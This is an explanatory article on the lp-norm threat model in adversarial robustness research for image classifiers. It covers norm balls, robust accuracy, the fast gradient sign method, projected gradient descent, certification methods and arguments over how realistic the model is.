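# The lp-norm threat model in adversarial robustness research: a tractable problem chosen over a realistic one

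## Adversarial examples, norms and threat models

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The field grew quickly after researchers found in 2013 that a change too small to see could make a neural network mislabel a photograph. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the literature at more than 3,000 papers. A large part of that work concerns image classifiers and one way of defining what an attacker may do to an image.

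### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, usually from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. A neural network turns the list into one score for each label, with the scores adding up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

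Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in two senses. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses it broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, including a spam message written from scratch to get past a filter. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses it narrowly, for input data "modified very slightly" so that a classifier gets it wrong. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) also includes similarity to an original in its definition. Ian Goodfellow has co-written papers using each sense. His later paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), adopts the broad sense and remarks that much of the recent literature had moved to a narrower one.

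The narrow sense is practical because researchers don't need anyone to label the altered input. If a photograph shows a cat and the change is tiny, the altered photograph still shows a cat, so the label in the dataset still applies. When an input is made from scratch, a person has to look at it and decide on the correct label.

### Measuring the size of a change

"Very slightly" needs a number, and the number comes from a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into a single size. Write δ for the list of changes, with one entry for each of the n values in the image. The lp norms are a family, one for each choice of p:

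‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Three members were already in wide use when Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, surveyed the attacks of the day. The l2 norm (p = 2) is ordinary straight-line length. The l-infinity norm is what the formula tends to as p grows without limit: the largest entry swamps the rest, and the result is the largest single alteration. The l0 norm counts the entries that changed at all and ignores by how much. (Strictly, l0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was, but the literature calls it one.)

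Take a greyscale image of four pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), and suppose an attacker turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9). The change is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Two pixels moved, so l0 is 2. The straight-line length is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = √0.25, so l2 is 0.5. The largest single move is 0.4, and that is l-infinity. A second attacker might instead shift all four pixels by 0.25, some up and some down:

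| Change to the four pixels | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two changes are the same size under l2, but the first is smaller under l0 and the second is smaller under l-infinity. Choosing a norm therefore means choosing which attacks count as small. A tight l0 limit still allows large changes to a few pixels, while a tight l-infinity limit allows slight changes to every pixel.

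For colour images, l0 can count either altered values or altered pixels. The software library *Foolbox* (2017) counts values, so a pixel whose red, green and blue all change adds three to the total. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so the same pixel adds one. This difference alone may make l0 figures from different papers impossible to compare.

None of these norms closely matches how similar two images look to people. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged this in 2016 and left the search for a better measure to others. Zhao (2026) acknowledges the same about l2 and l-infinity in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and gives the usual defence that each norm defines in explicit mathematical terms what the attacker may do.

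### Epsilon and the norm ball

Turning a norm into a rule requires a limit, written as the Greek letter epsilon (ε). The set of all inputs within ε of a given image is called the norm ball around that image. The ball is round under l2 but a box under l-infinity, because l-infinity lets each value change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change.

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The customary l-infinity limit is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The denominator is 255 because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker may change each value by up to eight steps, so a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

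That is a very small change to any one number, but the attacker may change all of them at once, in any combination. Counting only whole steps, and leaving aside values close to either end of the scale, the ball around a single photograph contains 17 to the power 3,072 different images, a number with 3,780 digits.

For l2, Croce and colleagues use ε = 0.5 on the same photographs. Neither ball contains the other. An attacker under the l2 limit can move a single number across half the scale, about sixteen times as far as the l-infinity limit permits. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, which the l-infinity limit permits, produces a change with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. The researchers who chose these values meant both to be small enough that a photograph's true label stays the same everywhere in its ball.

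### The threat model

Security researchers ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. A norm ball specifies only the permitted actions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

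An attacker may want to cause any error or a specific one. Let C be the classifier, x′ the altered image and y the true label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack as one that succeeds when C(x′) ≠ y, and a targeted attack as one that succeeds only when C(x′) equals a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. In some applications, attackers mainly want one kind of error. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and has little use for a detector that flags harmless programs as malicious.

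Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows it completely, including its weights (the numbers set by training). A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Researchers test mostly against white-box attackers, although this can seem unfair to the defender and NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that full knowledge allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. An older reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker with the same goal and permitted actions,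 but the reverse does not hold.

The norm ball belongs to the third part, permitted actions. These need some limit, because an attacker without one could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, or tamper with the model's weights, and no improvement to the classifier would help. Most defence papers therefore let the attacker move an input only within ε of its starting point. This adds two restrictions that are easy to overlook. The attacker must start from a test-set image, usually without choosing which, and must edit pixel values directly rather than, say, rearrange objects in front of a camera. Gilmer and colleagues used the name "standard rules" for the resulting game, in which the attacker receives a random test input and may move it anywhere inside a norm ball.

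Other fields may need other limits. Carlini and colleagues point out that for malicious software, the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the altered program still does its harm and gets past the detector. They also hold attackers to the limits the defender states. If a defence is claimed to resist changes with an l2 norm of up to 1.5, finding a successful change under some l-infinity limit is useful research but does not break the defence.

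### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted change. For n test images, with f(xᵢ) for the model's label on image xᵢ and yᵢ for the true label:

clean accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

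The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so each formula counts successes and divides by n. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted changes include making no change. The best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues list for ε = 8/255, an entry from March 2021, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of at most 66.56%. For about one test image in four, the model classified the original correctly but misclassified some altered copy inside the ball.

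The measure takes the worst case within each ball and then an average over the images. It makes no promise about any particular image.

For a very simple model, we can work out the exact answer by hand. Suppose a classifier scores the four-pixel image above by adding the first and third pixels, subtracting the second and fourth, and adding 0.8. It returns label A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The original image scores 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.1, so its label is A. An l-infinity attacker can lower the score by at most 4ε, by moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. Zhao gives the general rule that the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Here that is 0.1/4 = 0.025, so an attacker can change the label with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) but not with ε = 0.02.

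Deep networks have no such shortcut. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means, roughly, that nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network. The ball also contains far too many images to try them all. Researchers instead bound robust accuracy from above with attacks or from below with proofs.

A typical attack searches the ball for a change that makes the model mislabel the image. It computes whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the model's error, moves each number a small step in the direction that increases it, pulls back any that have left the ball, and repeats. If the label becomes wrong, the image does not count towards robust accuracy. If the search fails, a successful change may still exist in a part of the ball it didn't cover. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly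 and an attack breaks 300 of those. The model's robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack can only lower that figure.

The error always makes a defence look stronger than it is, sometimes far stronger. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks, one each for l0, l2 and l-infinity, and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks. The earlier success rate was low because the attacks were weak, which is why evaluators insist on adaptive attacks, designed for a particular defence after studying how it works.

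A proof instead gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One method starts with the interval of values that each number in the image may take and computes the resulting intervals layer by layer, ending with a lower and an upper bound on the score for every label. If the lower bound for the right label is above the upper bound for each of the others, no change inside the ball can alter the network's answer, and the image is certified robust. But the method ignores how the numbers depend on one another, so the intervals tend to grow wider than the true ranges at each layer, and it fails to certify many images that are in fact robust. If it certifies 400 of the 1,000 images, the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 60%. Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound, on the grounds that it is usually much closer to the true value.

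Even a perfect certificate covers only the images that someone has already checked. Carlini and colleagues observe that it proves nothing about new images, which are the ones the system's users care about.

The same nine researchers list defence against real adversaries first among the common reasons for studying adversarial robustness, citing malware and filters for indecent images as examples. They call the lp threat model "highly limited" but value it because its definition is precise enough to support careful work. If researchers choose a problem because they can measure it, it is unclear whether they can learn anything from their progress about the danger that motivated the research.

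## How the norm ball became the standard problem

### Limits that came from the application

Researchers were studying attacks on classifiers about ten years before anyone fooled a neural network with a slightly altered photograph. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its start to 2004 and object to the many newer papers that date it to 2014.

Much of the early work dealt with spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that a spam filter can get worse quickly after its release because spammers learn what it looks for. The paper treated this as a game and looked for the filter that does best against the spammer's best possible reply, assuming that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped that assumption and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a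 filter to get past it.

Lowd and Meek also measured the size of a change. Write b for the message the spammer would ideally send and x for the message actually sent, each as a list of features such as which words appear. In its linear form, Lowd and Meek's cost is:

cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − b₁| + a₂|x₂ − b₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − bₙ|

If every aᵢ equals 1, this is the l1 norm of the change. But each aᵢ represents the cost of a particular change to the spammer. Someone advertising a drug might set the cost of deleting its name at 10 and the cost of adding a harmless word at 0.1, so adding twenty harmless words, at a total cost of 2, would be much better than deleting the name. The spammer also starts from their own message, whereas under the standard rules the attacker is given a random starting point.

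Real spammers had to keep their messages readable, but the messages didn't have to resemble any earlier email. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words common in ordinary mail. In 2005 spammers began putting the text inside attached images, and when filters started reading text out of images, they covered the images with random noise. Malware must still do its harm, but attackers can insert code that never runs.

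Biggio and Roli's general framework lets the attacker choose from a set of possible modifications, and the application determines what is in the set. A norm ball is one such set. In their 2018 critique, Gilmer and colleagues don't object to norms as such. They exempt an older spam study that used an l0 limit, because the study gave a realistic reason for the limit.

### A discovery with no attacker in it

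Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started the small-perturbation literature in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted to understand what networks learn. Half of the paper is about what the units inside a network respond to, and no part of it mentions an attacker or a system that needs protecting.

They asked how far an image has to move before the network gives it some chosen wrong label l. Writing r for the change and f for the classifier, the problem is:

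minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

This is too hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues used a standard optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise c times the size of r plus a loss that is low when the network gives the label l. They searched for the value of c that gave the smallest successful change.

The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 colour steps.

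These changes did more damage than much larger random noise. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, distortions averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on a completely different set of digits, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained model.

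Szegedy and colleagues already measured changes with a norm and assumed that a tiny change doesn't normally alter what an image shows, and both features became part of the later standard. They had not yet fixed a limit ε on the size of the change, because they were looking for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify the image. They also didn't propose a defence. They trained a network on its own adversarial examples, but they did so to improve its ordinary accuracy. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best of the usual methods on a network of that size.

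### The fast gradient sign method

Running an optimiser for every image was too slow for large-scale training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster attack and gave a reason for limiting changes by the l-infinity norm.

The reason for using the l-infinity norm is that image files have limited precision. An image that stores each value in 8 bits loses any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should treat two inputs the same if every value differs by less than that. The l-infinity norm fits this condition because it limits the change to each value separately. This is a good argument for an ε of about 1/255, but the customary limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, and an 8-bit file preserves differences of that size.

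The attack is easiest to derive for a linear model like the four-pixel classifier described earlier, which gives each input value a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a change η, the score becomes:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

The attacker wants the added terms to be as large as possible, and may set each ηᵢ anywhere from −ε to ε. No term affects any other, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time, choosing ηᵢ = ε where the weight is positive and ηᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Each term then equals ε|wᵢ|, and the total is:

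largest increase = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The worst l-infinity change of size ε adds ε times the l1 norm of the weights to a linear model's output. For n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, this is εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though no input changes by more than ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. With an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, an attacker can raise the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel. When every weight has size 0.1, the score then typically moves by only 0.1 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.17. The attack is about 55 times as strong as noise of the same l-infinity size, which is why a model can stay accurate under noise and still fail badly against an attacker.

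(The l2 attacker's best move on the same model is to change each input in proportion to its weight. Under the usual limit of 0.5 this adds 0.5 × ‖w‖₂, or about 2.8.)

A deep network has no single list of weights connecting input to output. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the training loss J, which gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value goes up. Writing θ for the network's weights and y for the correct label, the altered image is:

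x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once and moves every value in the image by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a network that normally made very few errors got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging change in the whole ball. One such model with a 1.6% error rate at telling 3s from 7s had a 99% error rate on the altered digits.

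The method was fast enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted ordinary images and freshly altered ones equally in the training loss, and the error rate on fast gradient attacks dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%.

Each altered image kept the label of its original. They described this as using a labeler that "copies labels from nearby points".

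They also concluded that networks are vulnerable because the networks behave too much like linear models. This explanation has not held up as well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and reported that an image and its fast gradient counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network bends more along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The attack still works because it only needs the signs of the gradient to point in a harmful direction.

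### How the choice of norm spread

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner needed a way to measure the size of the perturbations in their attacks on defensive distillation. They said that each domain needs its own measure of distance, and for images they relied on earlier work suggesting that lp norms reasonably approximate human perception. They also gave two reasons unrelated to perception: most existing papers had used l0, l2 or l-infinity, and the designers of defensive distillation had claimed security under two of the three. To refute a claim about a particular norm, you have to attack under that norm. Using the same norms as earlier work makes sense for any one paper, but each new defence and each attack on it gave the next researcher another reason to keep using them.

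Mądry, Makelov and colleagues probably made the most influential choice in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wanted the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity between images. They picked the l-infinity ball because researchers had recently studied it as a natural choice, and cited Goodfellow and colleagues. They called more comprehensive notions of similarity an important direction for future work.

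Goodfellow and colleagues had justified the norm ball by the precision of image files. Mądry and colleagues instead treated it as a stand-in for human perception, and they set the limit at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Min-max training and projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as a single problem. Let S be the set of permitted changes and L the loss, which is high when the network does badly:

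minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change that most increases a given network's loss. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Earlier attacks approximate the inner maximum in different ways, and adversarial training is a way of minimising the whole expression. If the loss is low for every change in the permitted set S, no permitted attack can succeed.

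For the inner part they used projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. (The name comes from minimising the negative of the loss, and the attacker is actually climbing.) It begins at a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. Each round is a small fast gradient step followed by a projection.

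For many sets, finding the nearest point is a serious computation. For the l-infinity ball it is trivial. The squared distance from a point z to a candidate point u is (z₁ − u₁)² + … + (zₙ − uₙ)², and the ball only requires each uᵢ to lie between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Nothing links one value to another, so each can be made as close as possible by itself:

Π(z)ᵢ = xᵢ − ε if zᵢ is below that, xᵢ + ε if zᵢ is above that, and zᵢ otherwise

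This step only clips each value to its allowed range. The red value of 100 in the earlier example must stay between 92 and 108. If the attack starts at 103 with a step size of 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which is clipped to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. A second clip keeps the value between 0 and 255.

Projection onto the l2 ball is nearly as easy, since a change that is too long only needs to be shrunk by a single factor. The l1 ball takes more work. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) shrink every entry towards zero by the same amount, clip the result, and search for the amount that brings the total within the limit. This is still quick to compute.

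To train a CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on each batch of images, then updated the weights using the altered images. This takes about eight gradient computations where ordinary training takes one. Danskin's theorem implies that updating the weights on the altered images with the highest loss reduces the worst-case loss, but its conditions don't quite hold for these networks, and PGD finds those images only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied on observing that the loss kept falling in practice.

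The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack its accuracy was 45.8%, which the paper called "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under PGD. Networks trained on one-step fast gradient attacks at these limits adapted to that narrow kind of change and had no resistance to PGD.

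To test how well PGD finds the worst change, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball for a handful of test images. The runs ended in many different places, but the loss there was nearly always about the same. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that the ball might contain a few points with much higher loss that PGD never finds, so their 45.8% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, like any other attack result.

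The paper came with public code and an invitation to attack its trained networks. According to Croce and colleagues, testing new l-infinity attacks on those networks became common practice. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reported that well over fifty recent papers used the standard rules.

### Proofs inside the ball

The norm ball also made proofs of robustness possible. Szegedy and colleagues took a first step toward such a proof in 2013. For each layer of a network, they computed a Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify the l2 length of a change. Multiplying these bounds gives a limit for the whole network, and a small enough limit guarantees that no small change to the input can alter the label. The eight bounds they list for AlexNet multiply to roughly 790,000, which is too large to prove anything useful.

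Interval bounds follow a value's possible range through the network, as described earlier, and the arithmetic is short. Describe each range by its centre and its half-width, which at the input is ε. A linear layer with weights W and constants b transforms them as follows:

new centre = W × (old centre) + b

new half-width = |W| × (old half-width)

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. For a unit in the first layer the new half-width is ε‖w‖₁, the same quantity as in the fast gradient derivation, so the range is exact. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and for this step it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the range.

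A small example shows why the ranges become too wide in later layers. Suppose two units each copy an input x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but the method treats the two copies as if they could vary independently and returns a range from −2ε to 2ε. Croce and colleagues note that certified methods underestimate robustness especially when the network was not trained for certification.

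Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. Take any classifier f and build a new one, g, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on every value. Let p be the probability that f returns the leading label on a noisy copy, and suppose p is above one half. Then g's answer cannot change anywhere within an l2 distance

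R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the image. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by d. The leading label loses the most probability when f changes its answer at a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. In that worst case, its probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

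With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. This exceeds the customary l2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so the image counts as certified. The result gives only a weak guarantee in the l-infinity norm. With 3,072 inputs, the largest l-infinity ball that fits inside an l2 ball of radius 0.64 has ε = 0.64/√3,072, just under 3/255.

The guarantee from smoothing applies to g, which has to run f many times to classify one image, and too much noise makes f inaccurate. Researchers also can't compute p exactly for a deep network, so they estimate it from a large sample and use a conservative lower bound, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

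### What the ball makes easy

Most of this work depends on four convenient properties of the norm ball. They become clearer if we compare the ball with the set of all content-preserving changes, which are changes, however visible, that don't alter what the image shows.

Researchers give every image in the ball the original image's label, which is safe only when ε is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier can recover the right label. They mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a figure that only a weak attack could have produced. Content-preserving changes avoid this problem because they keep the label by definition.

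**Membership is checkable.** A computer can check whether an image is in the norm ball by subtracting the original image from it and comparing the size of the difference with ε. A person has to judge whether a cropped, recoloured and rotated photograph still shows the same cat. Even the visual similarity of two images has no exact measure. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that true perceptual distance cannot be computed efficiently, so its method uses a neural network's estimate, which may be wrong. Without an exact check, defining a threat model to include only changes that preserve the label is less useful, because someone still has to decide whether each change meets the definition.

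Projecting onto a norm ball takes little computation. An attack can take a step that exceeds the limit and then clip the result. If the requirement were instead that an image keep its content, there would be no formula for the nearest image that meets it. PGD needs such a formula, and so does min-max training in the form that Mądry and colleagues used. Norms don't help much in finding a substitute. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting most images sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one under any lp norm. In an extreme case, an image of alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, every value changes by 1, about 32 times the usual l-infinity limit.

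The norm ball makes results comparable, because two laboratories that report robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are estimating the same quantity. If they tried to measure robustness to any change that preserves content, their results would depend on which changes each laboratory thought to try and whom it asked to judge them.

Three of the four therefore fail for content-preserving changes as a whole. Researchers can recover some of them by considering only a narrower family, such as rotations up to a certain angle, but the result covers only that family.

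The norm ball is only relatively tractable. Exact evaluation is NP-hard, as noted earlier, even though some researchers defend the ball as a deliberately simple toy problem. In a ReLU network, for example, each unit either passes its input on or returns 0. If we knew which units did which, the network would be linear and the worst change to the input would be easy to find. With 100 units that could go either way, there may be up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Clever methods rule out most of them on small networks, but Croce and colleagues report that exact approaches do not scale to large ones.

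Results are therefore less comparable than they look, because two laboratories may be estimating the same quantity with attacks of different strength. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later work had shown to be less robust than their designers reported. They also found papers with what they call hardness inversion, where a defence seems to do better against a more powerful attacker. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so such a result means the stronger attack was not run properly.

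In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) still define an adversarial example as the change within an lp ball that maximises the loss, which is Mądry and colleagues' inner problem. The paper's defence tries to limit how much a network magnifies small changes, much as Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013. It enforces the limit only at sampled points, so the paper presents its robustness figures as measurements, not proofs.

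Shirian and colleagues say that norm-bounded sets make comparisons reproducible, but they also show that a single norm can leave out a lot. An l1 limit, for example, caps the total amount of change but doesn't restrict how the attacker spreads it. They therefore added a second norm, which capped the change to any single value at 32/255 or less. Under both limits, attacks on ordinary networks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change typically fell by 80%.

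## The case for the norm ball as a first test of security

The researchers who made the norm ball the standard threat model knew that it left out most of what an attacker could do. Several still defended it as a test that any secure classifier would have to pass and that anyone could run immediately.

### A toy problem that might generalize

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this is partly his own account, four years later, of what he had meant.

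In his keynote lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls norm balls "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists use for basic research. An attacker can send any input, so ideally researchers would measure a model's accuracy on all possible inputs. They can at least measure it in the region around labelled test images, by giving each nearby input the same label as the test image.

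If the norm ball is a first test of security, ε does not have to keep the change hidden. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes should be imperceptible, and recommends making ε as large as possible without changing the class. He compares norms on the same basis. Among the MNIST digits he shows, a 4 and a 9 are 2.83 apart under l2. Random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel has an l2 length of 4.8 but does not change a 4's class. An l2 limit large enough to allow the noise would also let an attacker turn some 4s into 9s. Under l-infinity, the noise measures 0.3 and the closest two different digits are 0.76 apart, so a limit of 0.3 allows the noise but not a change from one digit to another.

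A toy problem has to be easy to evaluate, and its solutions have to work elsewhere. The norm ball did poorly on both counts. Exact evaluation is NP-hard, and researchers kept announcing defences that later attacks broke. The 2018 critique, which Goodfellow co-wrote, observes that the best methods more or less optimize the metric directly and "seem not to generalize to other threat models".

Goodfellow never offered the toy problem as a model of real attacks. On a keynote slide, he described it as "not a current, applied security problem", and he told the audience that a practical benchmark for more realistic scenarios would be one of the best contributions anyone could make. In a footnote to the critique, he still calls work on small changes useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and says it may matter for security later.

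### Goodfellow's 2019 agenda

A year later, Goodfellow still thought defences against small changes were worth having. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) says that adversarial training and certified defences help models perform well when inputs differ from the training data, and that an eventual solution will need this, though most of the agenda is about what else a solution will need.

Robust accuracy, he points out, is "not truly worst case", because the starting images come at random. A real attacker may be able to look for one mistake and then send it again and again. If a classifier has an error rate of r on ordinary images, finding a mistake takes 1/r tries on average, and over m inputs the attacker achieves:

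error rate under attack ≈ (m − 1/r) / m

With r = 2% and m = 10,000, the attacker needs about 50 tries and then succeeds every time, for an error rate of about 99.5%. To hold the attacker to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Adversarial training doesn't help and often raises the ordinary error rate. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, misclassifies about one in 8 of them, while the same kind of network with ordinary training misclassifies about one in 21.

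Averaging over random starting points can still be the right measure. Goodfellow imagines a secure building where a guard photographs everyone who arrives, and an intruder who wears patterned glasses so that the face recognition system misidentifies the wearer as someone on the access list. If attackers can only test the glasses by turning up, every failure risks arrest. The share of people for whom some pair of glasses works is then a fair measure of how well the system deters intruders. This measure is much less useful if attackers can buy the same software and test it at home until they find someone whose face works.

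This is a good defence of one standard rule, the random starting point. It doesn't defend the other, because the glasses are plainly visible and fall outside any norm ball of the usual size.

### What failure in the ball proves

A better argument for the norm ball as a security test holds whether or not solutions generalize. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, concede that a model that is robust in the ball may not be robust to realistic attackers. But they hold that a model that is not robust in the ball is "almost certainly" not robust in more realistic settings. Mądry and Kolter make much the same argument in their 2018 tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*. They list several kinds of change a researcher might allow, including rotations, and leave a space for the audience to add others. They call the choice of which to allow "an important question (that we put aside)",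 but say researchers have to confront small lp changes whatever the answer.

Write B for the ball around an image and H for all the harmless changes to it, meaning those that preserve its content. The argument goes:

1. Every image in B is also in H.
2. A model that is robust to all harmless changes labels every image in H correctly.
3. That model therefore labels every image in B correctly.
4. So a model that gets any image in B wrong is not robust to all harmless changes.

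The same reasoning gives a bound on accuracy:

robust accuracy on H ≤ robust accuracy on B ≤ accuracy under any one attack inside B

Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% under PGD, so it can score at most 45.8% against an attacker who may make any harmless change. Finding this limit took little work, because nobody had to define H, the set of harmless changes, precisely or search it.

Proofs don't carry over in this way. In the earlier example of 400 certified images out of 1,000, robust accuracy on H could still be zero.

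The argument starts from the premise, which Croce and colleagues state openly, that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. If some images in the ball no longer fit their label, a classifier can be marked wrong for classifying them correctly, so failure in the ball does not prove that the classifier is flawed.

Applying the result to a real attacker requires assuming that the attacker can make every change in the ball. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that papers often assume direct control of the model's inputs without saying so, and that in malware detection or language modelling an attacker may struggle to work out what those inputs are. Someone who sticks a printed pattern on an object can't set 3,072 numbers one by one either. A network can therefore fail in the ball and still withstand an attacker with fewer options, which may be why the claim is qualified with "almost".

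Even a correct judgment about the classifier's security does not show whether the whole system is secure. Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers can add protection elsewhere. A voice assistant could tell its owner whenever it receives a command. The iPhone's face unlock checks a depth map and a heat map as well as an ordinary picture, so fooling the picture classifier alone may not unlock the phone.

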